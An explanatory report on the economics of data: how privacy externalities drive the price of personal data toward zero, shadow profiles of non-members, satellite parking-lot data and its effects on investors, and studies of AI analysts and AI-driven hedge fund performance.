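### How large markets drive the price toward zero

A platform can get around such resistance by approaching people in sequence, with each offer conditional on the earlier people having accepted. It would pay the first sister $100 and the second $36, well below the $200 it would pay two unrelated people. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, show that under this scheme the total paid to a large population grows no faster than the logarithm of its size.

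Their main model also explains where the loss of privacy comes from, which Acemoglu and colleagues take as given. It has many consumers, one producer and one data intermediary. Each consumer knows only imperfectly what the producer's product is worth to her. The intermediary first offers each consumer a payment for her data, which she accepts or refuses, and then offers the data to the producer for a fee. After the consumers receive their own signals about the product's worth to them, the intermediary passes on what it collected to the producer and to all the consumers, including any who refused. The producer then sets prices, and the consumers decide how much to buy. Consumers lose because a better-informed producer charges more when they want the product more, but they also learn from each other's data.

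Let G be the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that a set of data explains. The payment to each consumer is then

payment = ⅜ × (G with everyone's data − G without hers)

For example, suppose the model describes a new gadget that is worth the same to every buyer, though nobody knows exactly how much. Its value has a standard deviation of $10, each buyer's private guess has an independent error with the same standard deviation, and each buyer purchases one unit fewer for every extra dollar in price.

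| Consumers | Payment to each | Total payments | Fee the producer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.75 | $18.75 | $12.50 |
| 2 | $6.25 | $12.50 | $33 |
| 10 | $0.34 | $3.41 | $227 |
| 100 | $0.004 | $0.37 | $2,475 |

With one consumer there is no deal, because she would lose more than the producer would gain. With two, the intermediary makes a profit. With a hundred, each consumer ends up about $12.60 worse off than if nobody had shared, and is paid less than half a cent for her data. Refusing would save her only that same amount, so she might as well accept.

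The gadget is an extreme case because everyone values it equally. In more realistic markets, the payment still falls toward zero as the number of consumers grows, but only if the intermediary removes their names. Data with names attached reveal each person's quirks, which the intermediary can't learn from anyone else and so has to pay for. Without names, the producer learns only the general level of demand, which any one person barely affects. Bergemann and colleagues find that the intermediary earns more by anonymizing the data of similar consumers, even though the producer then pays less. Anonymity protects these consumers from personalized prices, but it also greatly reduces what they are paid for their data.

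Both models give the buyer of data all the bargaining power. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that people are paid in money, though most platforms offer free services instead. The price in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can stand for either. Both models assume that people have a fair idea of how much others reveal about them, but many probably don't. A sister who did not realize that the platform already knew 64% of what it wanted would turn down $36 and be no better protected than before. Neither model measures how large these effects are in practice, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for research that does.

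### When other people's data help

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, data from strangers can make a consumer better off if she has a lot to learn from them. Their formulas imply that consumers gain, even before any payment, when each consumer's own information explains less than a quarter of the variation that the pooled data explain. A buyer's own guess about the gadget explained half the variation, which was too much for her to gain. If the guesses had been much noisier, with an error variance more than three times the variance of the gadget's value, a large group of buyers would have gained from pooling them.

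Each driver's location data, for example, help nearby drivers avoid a jam, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone charging them more. Bergemann and colleagues also discuss a case with health data, in which patients differ in how much they need a therapy but all misjudge it in the same way, perhaps because they share a mistaken view of its risks. Pooling their judgments reveals the shared error, and each patient can subtract it from her own. The producer learns nothing from the other patients' data about the needs of a patient who has kept hers private.

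In this case, no patient's data can substitute for another's, so the intermediary has to compensate each patient in full and can't make a profit. As a result, data that would benefit everyone may go uncollected, while data that help a seller against its customers are cheap to collect. The models therefore don't support a general conclusion that people share too much.

### People who never signed up

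These models assume that correlations between people exist. Research on social networks shows that real correlations are strong enough to reveal something about people who have no account. Garcia, Goel and colleagues explain in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* that a network can gather contact lists through its users' phones and see which addresses don't belong to any account. If a non-user appears in many lists, the network knows some of that person's friends.

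*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) uses the term "full shadow profile" for a profile of a non-member built from members' data, and tests the idea on data from Friendster, an early social network. The researchers divided people into insiders and outsiders, and built each outsider's profile using only links from insiders who had shared their contacts. They ran the test with 50%, 70% and 90% of insiders sharing. They noted that the proportion on Facebook's phone app would be closer to 100%, because every user at the time had to agree to give it access to their contacts.

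Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested how well a network's data predicted outsiders' sexual orientation and relationship status at past stages of its growth. Such predictions are possible because friendships follow patterns. Straight women, for instance, were more likely to be friends with men. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more users disclosed their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other, probably because the network has a record of an outsider's friendship only if the friend has joined and shared their contacts. If 20 of an outsider's 100 friends have joined and half of those share their contacts, the network has a record of 10 of the friendships. If 60 have joined and nine in ten share, it has a record of 54.

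Even ties between two people outside a social network are partly predictable. *What Online Social Networks May Know About Non-Members* (infoDOCKET, 2012) reports that researchers at Heidelberg University used contact data to predict which pairs of non-members knew each other, and about 40% of their predictions were correct under certain conditions. That is weak evidence about any one pair, but far better than chance, since two people picked at random would almost never know each other.

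This research doesn't prove that companies keep such profiles, as Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* points out about Garcia's results. Researchers can also only test predictions about outsiders whose real traits or friendships they can check, and people who avoid social networks altogether may be less like their friends than those who haven't joined yet.

### What one person's consent decides

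About 270,000 people downloaded the app that supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Through them, the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users, more than 300 for each person who downloaded the app. It then used the profiles to train a program that chose political advertisements for those users and others. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen recounts these figures in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) and argues that the data economy normally works this way, with companies collecting data mainly to learn how groups of people behave and then applying what they learn to anyone who shares the group's features.

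Viljoen distinguishes two kinds of relations that data create. A vertical relation connects a person to the company that collects her data, and privacy law is mostly about this kind. A horizontal relation connects her to everyone who resembles her in some way that the company uses. Even if her relation with the company is fair, her data can still expose those people.

She illustrates this with an invented company that identifies gang members by their tattoos. In the first version, the police photograph a tattoo on a prisoner, Adam, and the company uses the image to flag Ben, who has the same tattoo. The police then detain Ben. Giving Adam a right to refuse would probably protect Ben too, because Adam would use it. In the second version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He uploads a picture of his tattoo to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo,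 hoping to help identify other members. Adam has consented freely and approves of the result, but Ben is in the same position as before.

The right remedy for Ben seems to be a rule against police detaining people over a tattoo. It would protect him whatever data the company had, since the harm comes from the power to act on an inference. But Adam's consent still can't settle whether the use of the data is fair to Ben. Giving Ben a veto wouldn't work either, because everyone with a similar tattoo would need one too, and by the same logic a single driver could stop a traffic map.

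Existing rights do little for someone in Ben's position. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey imagines that Alice agrees to share health data from a wearable device, and that the data contribute to a model that detects a raised cancer risk in her ZIP code. An insurer may then screen her neighbor Bob more closely. Under most laws he would get no notice and could not ask to see the data, because he never dealt with the company and it has not identified him. Colorado goes further than most, requiring companies to delete some sensitive inferences within hours unless the person consents. But a company can't ask people for consent if it doesn't know who they are.

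In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that stronger protection for each individual might even make matters worse. He imagines job seekers who would rather not tell employers whether they plan to have children. Suppose a system collects their answers under differential privacy, a technique that prevents any one person's answer from noticeably affecting the published results. Each applicant can now answer safely, so they all do. The system learns how plans for children relate to facts that employers can already see, such as age or work history, and employers use that pattern to screen out likely parents, including applicants who never answered. Kasy compares this to subsidizing carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change, since one person's emissions or answers make almost no difference but everyone's together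 cause the harm.

Colla Rizzi's formula supports him on this point. It implies that a firm with 900 past cases has already learned 99% of what it can from a characteristic that explains a tenth of the variation, and that losing one case lowers that share by about a thousandth of a percentage point. Only a large group that withholds its data together can keep the firm from learning the pattern. Kasy and Viljoen therefore want the people affected to decide collectively what companies may collect and for what purpose. Viljoen acknowledges that some people lose from such decisions while others win, and a vote among everyone with a tattoo might well go against Ben.

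Kasy's example also requires the pattern to predict well, and it predicts parenthood only moderately well. An employer who used the Dutch contest's best model based on government records to avoid hiring future parents would turn away nearly as many people who were not about to become parents as people who were.

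## Do investors with behavioral data profit at others' expense?

An investor who knows more about a company's sales can profit by trading its shares with someone who knows less. Many investors now buy this kind of knowledge as *alternative data*, which is data from sources other than company reports, prices and official statistics. It includes card payments, satellite images, phone locations and text scraped from websites. Much of it is behavioral data, but the likely losers are other investors, and rarely the shoppers who generate it.

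The market for this data is growing, but it is smaller than some reports suggest. Neudata, a company that connects buyers and sellers of data, estimates in *Alternative data market trends in 2026* (2026) that investment managers spent about $2.8 billion on alternative data in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It analyzed 2,805 datasets, up from 2,215 in 2024. Its earlier estimate for 2025, in *How big is the alternative data market for investment managers?*, was $3.3 billion to $15.4 billion, and some reports still cite the top of that range as the actual size. Neudata now says spending could reach $23.1 billion by 2030 if growth trends persist, but at 17% a year it would reach only about $6 billion.

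Surveys suggest that most professional investors use alternative data. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler surveyed 107 people at hedge funds, private equity firms and venture capital firms in late 2025 for *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026). It found that 90% used alternative data, up from 67% a year earlier, and that more than two-thirds had budgets above $1 million. Crisil Coalition Greenwich surveyed 56 investment firms that autumn for *Alternative data 2025*, and 63% planned to spend more. About three-quarters already used such data, according to the company's *AI Fuels Buy-Side Spending Boom on Alternative Data*.

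The figures on AI use are less consistent. Everyone in Lowenstein Sandler's survey reported using AI at least moderately for investment research, portfolio decisions or trading, which suggests the sample was unusually enthusiastic about AI. In Neudata's survey of buyers, 31% said their firms used AI to optimize investment or trading strategies, while 66% said they used it mainly to work more efficiently.

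### Why costly information has to pay

Competition among well-informed investors moves prices toward reflecting what they know, but it can't entirely remove their advantage when information is costly. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already revealed everything, nobody who paid for information could earn the money back, so nobody would pay. Prices would then contain no costly information, and the first person to buy some would profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices only partially reflect what informed traders know, so people who spend money on information earn a return.

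Their model is different, but the dealer market described earlier, in which a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, illustrates the argument. As the proportion of informed traders rises, each of them gains less and everyone else loses more on average.

| Share of traders who are informed | Informed trader's gain per trade | Other traders' average loss per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $10 | $0 |
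| 20% | $8 | $2 |
| 40% | $6 | $4 |
| 80% | $2 | $8 |

Suppose the information costs $6 per trade. Buying it is profitable while fewer than 40% of traders have it, so more people buy it until the share reaches 40%. At that point informed traders only break even. The other traders lose $4 per trade, and that money goes to whoever sells the data. A firm that can process the data more cheaply than its rivals would keep some of the money.

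The example also depends on uninformed traders continuing to trade. Some sell because they need cash or buy because they are saving for retirement, and others wrongly think they are better informed than the people they trade with. If they all stopped, informed traders would have nobody to profit from.

### Counting cars from space

In 2011, a company called RS Metrics began selling investors daily counts of cars in store parking lots, made by software from satellite images and checked by people. Access cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and the typical customers were hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, used these counts to study what happens when only some investors can see valuable data. They had 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores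 belonging to 44 major US retailers from 2011 to 2017.

For each retailer and quarter, the researchers compared the percentage of parking spaces in use with the percentage at the same stores a year earlier. At 1,210 Target stores, for example, 26.4% of spaces were full in the third quarter of 2016, down from 26.9% a year before. The measure is crude because the satellites pass over only between late morning and early afternoon, can't see into underground garages, and can't see through clouds. Changes in parking had a correlation of just 0.12 with a stock's return around the retailer's next earnings report, so they explained about 1.5% of the variation in those returns.

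Katona and colleagues calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose parking lots had filled up most and *short selling* the 25% whose lots had emptied most. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Over the three days around the earnings reports, the retailers with fuller lots beat the market by 1.6%. Those with emptier lots trailed it by nearly 3%, even after subtracting the cost of borrowing the shares. The car counts were more useful for bad news because a drop in parking predicted sales almost three times as strongly as a rise.

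The sample has about 23 retailers in an average quarter, with roughly six in each of the two groups. A fund that put $1 million into each position, four times a year, would have made about $1.1 million a year before trading and data costs. Someone with $10,000 in each position would have made about $11,000, far less than the price of the data, so the price alone was enough to exclude small investors.

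Investors seem to have used the car counts. When vendors began covering a retailer, they also released its past counts. Qiu, Shu and Wang (2021), in *Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data*, used these to check whether trading had followed the number of cars before anyone could buy the data. Short sellers and hedge funds responded strongly to the counts after the release but not before it.

Katona and colleagues estimated the effect of coverage by comparing each retailer, before and after RS Metrics began to cover it, with uncovered competitors of similar size (2.4 on average). Short sellers became better informed. After coverage began, an unusually large increase in borrowed shares before an earnings report (one standard deviation) predicted that the return around the report would be 2.4 percentage points lower, relative to the uncovered competitors. Unusually large net buying by individuals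 predicted a return 2.6 points lower. Over the same period, individuals had become better at anticipating news about the uncovered retailers but not about the covered ones. Their trading in covered retailers was worse by comparison almost entirely because of their purchases.

Individuals couldn't simply copy the short sellers, because the public saw figures on short selling only twice a month and with a delay. The evidence about individuals is weaker than that about short sellers. Katona and colleagues had to guess which trades came from individuals by looking for prices just above or below a round penny, and in a later experiment by other researchers this method missed 65% of individuals' trades. Katona and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways that address known flaws in the method, and still found that individuals' purchases had become less informed.

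*Liquidity*, or how cheaply investors can trade an asset without moving its price, also fell. In the weeks before an earnings report, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 19% of its average, as happens in the dealer market when more traders are informed. The effect was concentrated in smaller, younger and more volatile retailers, which the public already knew less about.

*Price discovery*, the process by which prices come to reflect new information, did not improve at first. Share prices barely moved before the earnings reports, so the informed investors made most of their profit when the reports came out. Prices began to reflect the news significantly earlier only about three years after coverage started. Katona and colleagues attribute the change to growing use of alternative data.

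Funds in this market needed money to buy access to the data, skill to analyze millions of observations, and the ability to borrow shares to profit from bad news. All three contributed to their advantage, but the study can't separate their effects. Even if the data had been free, many individuals would still have lacked the skill and the ability to borrow shares.

### What other investors lose

Someone who bought $1,000 of shares in one of the retailers with emptier lots just before its earnings report lost about $30 compared with the market. The report would have caused that loss even if nobody had counted cars. Without short sellers, the buyer would have bought the shares from another uninformed investor, who would have avoided the loss by luck. Over many trades, these gains and losses cancel out among uninformed investors. When informed investors are selling, some of the gains go to them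 instead, and uninformed investors lose as a group. Katona and colleagues' results suggest that this happened, but the researchers warn against interpreting the results as a one-to-one transfer of wealth from individuals to short sellers.

The cost of lower liquidity is easier to estimate. Coverage widened the gap between buying and selling prices by a little over half a cent per share, so someone who bought and later sold 100 shares at that time of the quarter would have paid about 60 cents more. This is trivial for an individual, but everyone who trades the shares pays it, including pension funds that don't use parking lot data.

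Investors who know that others are better informed might demand a discount before buying. *Is Information Risk Priced?*, a study in *Management Science*, tests this with cloud cover, which makes satellite counts harder to obtain and less accurate. The researchers used cloud cover to measure each retailer's exposure to the information gap between investors. Retailers with more exposure had lower liquidity and higher returns afterward, and the researchers say the weather's other effects don't explain the pattern. They also found that short selling was more profitable on clear days.

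Higher future returns imply a lower current price. If the researchers are right, this discount partly compensates people who buy the shares without satellite data for their disadvantage. The cost then falls on those who already owned the shares when the discount appeared, and on retailers that want to raise money by issuing new ones.

Clouds also affect the oil market, where traders use satellites to estimate how much crude oil is in storage. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, who found that oil prices responded more to the US government's inventory announcements after cloudy weeks than after clear ones. After a clear week, some traders had presumably already estimated the figure and traded on it. This comparison is cleaner than the one between retailers because traders and data providers can't control the weather, while RS Metrics chose which retailers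 to cover. The finding implies that prices can reflect satellite data quickly, and that people who wait for the free official figure get it after part of the price change has happened.

### Fund managers who lost their advantage

Individuals were not the only investors to fall behind. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, studied nearly 4,000 US mutual funds whose managers choose their own shares, and 48 retailers that RS Metrics began to cover. They measured how well a fund picked each stock by multiplying two numbers:

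picking = (stock's share of the fund − stock's share of the market) × abnormal return

An *abnormal return* is the return above what an investment's risk or the market's movement would explain. If a fund puts 3% of its money into a retailer that makes up 1% of the market, and the retailer's abnormal return is 10%, the decision to hold the extra 2% adds 0.2 percentage points to the fund's return.

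After RS Metrics began covering a stock, funds' picking performance in that stock over a one-year horizon fell by 0.11 percentage points relative to other stocks in the same fund. Before coverage, funds had picked these stocks better than others by about 0.09 points, so they lost roughly their whole advantage. The average fund in the sample managed $1.5 billion, so a 0.11-point drop amounts to about $1.6 million a year for each covered stock. The true figure for a large fund may be lower, because small funds tend to make more concentrated bets.

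The decline was largest among the best-informed managers. It was 10 to 20 times as large for funds that specialized in the retailer's industry as for other funds, and four to five times as large for funds located near a retailer's headquarters or its largest cluster of stores. Earlier research had found that investors traded profitably on the sales of nearby stores, which a satellite can observe from anywhere. Funds that had picked a stock poorly before coverage saw no significant change. The decline seems to have been smaller among funds that rely on statistical models, which are more likely to buy and use such data, though Bonelli and Foucault could not see which funds had bought it.

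The number of funds holding a stock covered by satellite data fell by about 20%, or 11 of the 57 funds that held an average stock, while the number holding uncovered companies in the same industry or area rose by about 10%. This shift probably limited the damage to the funds' clients, as managers could still use their skills where no satellite data was for sale.

Before satellite data was available, the specialists also profited at the expense of less-informed investors. Some of what Bonelli and Foucault measured is therefore a transfer from one group of informed investors to another, and a household with no stake in either group may not have noticed any difference.

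Their theory also allows for the opposite result. Car counts reveal current sales, which specialists had also been trying to estimate. But suppose a manager's skill lies in judging whether a company's new strategy will work. If other investors' data make the price reflect current sales more accurately, she faces less uncertainty about sales and can bet more confidently on the strategy. Alternative data would then help her even if she never bought any. Bonelli and Foucault found no sign of this with parking-lot data, but they caution that it could happen with data on other aspects of a business.

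### Outsiders catch up with insiders

A company's managers know its sales before anyone else does, and satellite data narrow that gap. In 2019 Christina Zhu published research on satellite car counts from Orbital Insight. According to Qiu and colleagues, she found that after the counts went on sale, managers made less money trading their own companies' shares, the companies wasted less on poor investments, and share prices became more efficient.

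Large investors can also use the data to put pressure on managers. Qiu and colleagues describe how the hedge fund D.E. Shaw used two years of satellite images to argue that the home-improvement chain Lowe's was attracting too few customers compared with Home Depot. The researchers then tested whether such pressure had a broader effect, using 142 retailers covered by either vendor. After coverage began, the share of earnings that retailers paid out as dividends rose by an average of 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. The rise was largest at companies with poor investment opportunities and at those whose managers were hard to remove. Companies funded the increase by investing less, but hardly cut research and development.

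Qiu and colleagues interpret this as investors stopping managers from wasting money. Coverage expanded most in 2016, and anything else that affected the large covered chains but not their smaller competitors in those years could have contributed. The researchers found no difference in trend between the two groups before coverage, which makes that explanation less likely.

If they are right, small shareholders who hold their shares benefit from data they have never seen, because every share receives the same dividend. The same car counts therefore reduced the information asymmetry between managers and large investors, but increased it between large investors and individuals who trade. Whether an individual gained or lost depends largely on how often she traded around earnings reports.

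### Do the returns fade as more funds buy?

In the dealer market, more traders buy information when it gets cheaper, and their trading profits fall until they just cover its new price. If that price dropped from $6 per trade to $2, the share of informed traders would rise from 40% to 80%. Dugast and Foucault (2025), in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. In their model, more data always make prices more informative, which can reduce the average performance of professional investors.

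The evidence from parking lots fits this theory. Katona and colleagues found an improvement after three years, and Bonelli and Foucault, whose sample runs to 2020, found that prices moved about half a percentage point less around the earnings reports of covered companies, so a fund that traded just before a report would have had less to gain. Katona and colleagues did not detect an improvement on average, perhaps because Bonelli and Foucault's sample covers more years or because the two studies measured price discovery differently.

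Practitioners broadly agree that datasets lose value as they become popular, though they offer little hard evidence. Institutional Investor's *Big Data Too Popular for its Own Good* reported this concern several years ago, when a survey of 40 senior employees found that the average firm spent about $900,000 a year on alternative data. In *Quants say big data is all buzz, no alpha*, Mike Chen of the investment firm PanAgora said that if 20 people use the same dataset, the opportunity disappears "in a heartbeat", so his firm collects its own.

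Neudata estimates that the average dataset now has about 20 clients, down from 25 in 2024, and argues that most datasets are not becoming more crowded. Neudata serves companies that sell data, so it has some interest in that conclusion. The average could also have fallen simply because new datasets start with few clients. Multiplying Neudata's figures for the number of datasets and the average number of clients gives about 55,000 subscriptions in 2024 and 56,000 in 2025, although there were 590 more datasets in 2025. So the most popular datasets may be as crowded as ever.

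Another common complaint is that strategies do worse in real trading than in tests on past data. In a panel discussion on the market in 2026, reported by A-Team Insight, one speaker said that strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 on past data routinely fall to 0.8 in real trading. The Sharpe ratio divides the excess return, meaning the return above that of a safe investment, by its volatility, so such a strategy earns about a third as much excess return for the same risk. Crowding may be one reason, but an analyst who tests hundreds of strategies on past data will also find some that worked by chance, and these would do worse in real trading even if nobody else used them.

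Combining datasets may slow the decline in returns. Katona and colleagues found that an investor with car counts from both RS Metrics and Orbital Insight could have earned more than with RS Metrics alone, although the two companies obtained images from the same satellites. A combination is also harder for rivals to copy than a single purchase. None of this evidence tracks the returns on one dataset as more investors buy it, so it can't show how quickly they fade.

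### How far the parking lots generalize

These studies are unusually detailed, but they all concern large US retailers with open-air parking, and most rely on data from the same one or two vendors. Bonelli and Foucault found that a company's market value was the only reliable predictor of whether RS Metrics would cover it. The effects on liquidity were strongest among the smaller retailers in the sample, so they might be even stronger for small companies outside it if vendors sold data on them. Investors may also have had other alternative data on the comparison companies, such as card payments, in which case the studies measure only what satellite data added and understate the total effect of alternative data.

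Car counts are a direct but noisy sign of sales in the current quarter. Card payment data should measure those sales more accurately, and may give investors who buy the data a larger advantage for a while. It is less clear that such data help predict a company's distant future. Bonelli and Foucault cite research by Dessaint and colleagues in which new data from social media made analysts' short-term forecasts more informative and their long-term forecasts less so. Katona and colleagues cite other research that found some alternative data have lasting predictive power.

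These studies also cover years before large language models were widely used. Many managers in Bonelli and Foucault's study probably lacked the skills to analyze millions of car counts. David Easthope of Crisil Coalition Greenwich says that finding patterns in text and other messy data once required programming and data science, and that an investor with an AI chat tool can now do it in seconds. If so, a lack of analytical skill is becoming less of a barrier, but investors still have to pay for the data. In Lowenstein Sandler's survey, 81% of respondents had seen prices rise for data products that include AI. The dealer market suggests why sellers can charge more. When many buyers can analyze the same data equally well, competition among them passes most of the profit to the data's owner.

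## Can an AI analyst gain a lasting advantage from public records?

Funds that bought satellite counts of parked cars had data that most investors lacked, but anyone can get company accounts, share prices and regulatory filings at little or no cost. An investor who profits from these public records does so through better analysis, which rivals can learn to copy. The advantage may therefore be large but temporary.

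### Reworking 3,300 real portfolios

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tried to measure what better analysis of public records would have been worth to mutual funds. They built an AI analyst and let it adjust the funds' past holdings. Walsh (2025) explains how it worked in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*.

The researchers first trained the AI analyst on data from 1980 to 1990 to learn how 170 variables from public sources, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' filings, related to later share performance. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), the model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a company. The researchers retrained it every year on a growing set of past data.

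For each quarter from 1990 to 2020, the AI analyst started with a fund's actual holdings. It sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar shares that it expected to do better. If a holding looked particularly bad, it sold the shares and put the money into an index fund, which tracks the market. The fund's level of risk and number of holdings had to stay about the same. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the gain or loss from these changes, then restored the real holdings.

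The managers had beaten comparable shares by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million, nearly five times the $3.6 million that the average fund charged in fees. Over the managers' whole records, it beat 93% of them while taking less risk. It relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and the value of the shares traded. It did just as well when it built its own portfolio, so its results did not depend on the managers' choices. DeHaan said the team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

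### Does the gain measure a cost?

DeHaan and colleagues interpret the $17.1 million as evidence of the cost of processing public information. In standard theory, a manager keeps hiring analysts and buying computers as long as another dollar of spending brings in more than a dollar. If managers left $17.1 million a quarter unclaimed, claiming it must have cost them at least that much. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about costly information, except that here the data are free and the cost is in analyzing them.

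Most of the gain goes to the fund's clients, but the reasoning relies on the manager keeping it. If a fund charges 1% of its assets a year, an extra $17.1 million in the fund would bring the manager about $43,000 in additional fees over the next quarter, and about $1.7 million over ten years if the money stayed. Good results also attract new clients, which adds to the manager's reward. Even so, a manager might turn down an analysis that cost $5 million and earned clients $17.1 million, so the true cost could be well below the researchers' lower bound.

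For much of the period, managers could not have bought the AI analyst. Leo Breiman published the random forest method in 2001, and computers that could run it cheaply on thousands of shares came later. Walsh writes that a firm could have done the same work by hiring enough quants (specialists in statistical investing), but in the 1990s they would have had to invent the method first. The gain in those years measures the value of a tool that did not exist, so it is hard to interpret as a cost.

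The experiment is also a backtest, a test of a strategy on past data. The model was trained only on earlier data, but the researchers chose its method and its 170 variables decades later, when published research had already identified many facts that predict returns. An analyst in 1990 would have had to guess which variables to include.

A real fund would have paid trading costs too. The AI analyst changed about half of the holdings every quarter. At a 1% annual fee, the average fund would have held about $1.4 billion, so each quarter it would have sold about $700 million of shares and bought about the same amount. Trading costs of about 1.2% of the value traded would erase the whole gain. Costs that high are implausible for shares of large companies but possible for those of small companies, which are harder to trade.

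Each simulated fund was also the only one using the tool. Noh told Walsh that if every investor had it, "much of the advantage would go away". The study is good evidence that managers left useful public information unused, but it can't show what a fund would earn today with competitors running similar models.

### Predicting what rivals will do

An AI analyst can also study other investors. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained models to predict the trading decisions of 1,706 actively managed US share funds between 1990 and 2023. The models learned from twenty quarters of a fund's holdings and from data on the companies, the economy and similar funds, and were then tested on the next eight quarters. For each holding, they predicted whether the fund would buy more, sell some or hold, with any change under 1% counted as holding.

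The models predicted the fund's actions correctly 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing its most common action. Cohen and colleagues used a type of neural network invented in 1997, which is much simpler than a large language model, so many rivals could probably make similar predictions.

A rival who expects a large fund to buy a share can buy it first and sell it to the fund at a higher price. Other investors could copy a fund's routine decisions without paying its fee. Clients could also use the predictions to judge which managers do something a program can't. Cohen and colleagues are mainly interested in this last use, and argue that managers shouldn't be paid for work that others can replicate cheaply.

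Trading ahead of a fund would be harder than the 71% suggests. That figure includes decisions not to trade, which give a rival little to exploit. The model also predicts the direction of a trade but not its size (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). It was worse at predicting trades by larger funds and changes to a fund's biggest holdings, which are the trades most likely to move prices. Funds also publish their holdings weeks after a quarter ends, by which time they may have already made many of the next quarter's trades.

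The way Cohen and colleagues filled gaps in the data may also have made prediction look easier. Some funds reported holdings only twice a year, and the researchers carried the last known figures forward when a month was missing. A fund would then seem to have changed nothing between reports, which would raise the scores of both the simple guess and the model.

The predictable decisions were also the less profitable ones, so someone who copied only those would have copied the weaker part of a fund. Holdings the model predicted incorrectly returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for those it predicted correctly. The least predictable fifth of managers beat similar funds by 0.36% over four quarters, while the most predictable fifth trailed by 0.42%.

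Cohen and colleagues suggest that other investors may anticipate predictable trades and move prices before the fund acts. If so, rivals were already exploiting some of these patterns. But managers who follow a routine may instead know less, which would also explain the difference in returns. Managers could also respond to better prediction by disguising their habits, which would make the models less accurate.

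### An early lead that disappeared

Hedge funds have used AI to choose investments long enough to show what happens to an early lead. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, classified 7,896 US hedge funds by their strategy descriptions. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if it described using AI to make predictions and generate trading signals, so using AI only to summarize documents did not qualify.

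Before 2017, AI-driven hedge funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds, or roughly 6% a year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). In later years, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. On average, the monthly advantage shrank by about 0.06 points each year, a rate that would erase a 0.5-point lead in about eight years. Funds that adopted AI early also lost their lead.

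The early lead might have come from the firms rather than their use of AI, since a firm with a large AI team may also have better traders and cheaper access to markets. Chen, Sialm and Xu therefore compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same firm ran without AI. The AI-driven funds earned about 0.35 points a month more, which suggests that the strategies themselves added something. The comparison is imperfect because two funds at one firm may invest in different markets. The single figure also doesn't show whether AI-driven funds still beat their siblings after 2017.

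The decline does not seem to come from AI-driven funds finding the same patterns and competing away the profit. Funds making the same trades would have gained and lost together, but the AI-driven funds' returns had an average correlation of only 0.021 with one another, compared with 0.124 among other hedge funds with similar strategies. An earlier version from August 2025, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI-driven funds moved together more than others did. The finding on correlation evidently depends on choices that the researchers revised, so it is less secure than the decline itself, which both versions report.

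Even if AI-driven funds did not copy one another, other investors could have found the same patterns by different methods, or the patterns could have stopped working. Most of the money in AI-driven funds is in strategies that trade liquid assets across many markets, where prices are public and competition is strong. The decline may therefore be slower among small companies or in markets with less data.

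The AI-driven funds were also so few that a modest advantage could easily go undetected. They made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds studied in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. An investor might want them just for their low correlation with one another. By the earlier formula for averages of correlated errors, spreading money over many such funds would remove about 98% of the variance of a typical fund's returns, compared with 88% for other hedge funds.

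Newer AI may have created another advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, hedge funds that adopted generative AI, the kind that writes text, earned abnormal returns 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year higher than those of non-adopters. Smaller and younger hedge funds had no significant gain. Both this result and that of Chen, Sialm and Xu can be true, because the 2025 study measures reliance on AI across a firm, including its research, while Chen, Sialm and Xu looked for AI in the trading strategy. The newer advantage could shrink as the older one did.

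### Backtests in which the model may know the outcome

A random forest trained on data up to 1995 can be tested on 1996 because it contains no information about that year. A large language model is much harder to test on the past because its training text may describe what happened. For example, the training text of a model trained in 2025 may include reports that the chipmaker Nvidia's share price soared after March 2023. If the model is asked to choose shares for that month, giving it only earlier news does not remove what it learned in training.

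*LiveOption* (2026) tested eight AI models as options traders on market data from 2025. Two of the models had training data that ended before 2025, one had data from throughout the year, and one had data from part of it. The developers of the other four did not publish a cutoff date. *LiveOption* acknowledges that some models may have recalled the results from training.

Many studies do less to address this. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of language models that trade. The question of what the model might remember applied to 16 of them, but 11 did not mention it and none of the other five dealt with it fully. Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but the sample includes several well-known systems.

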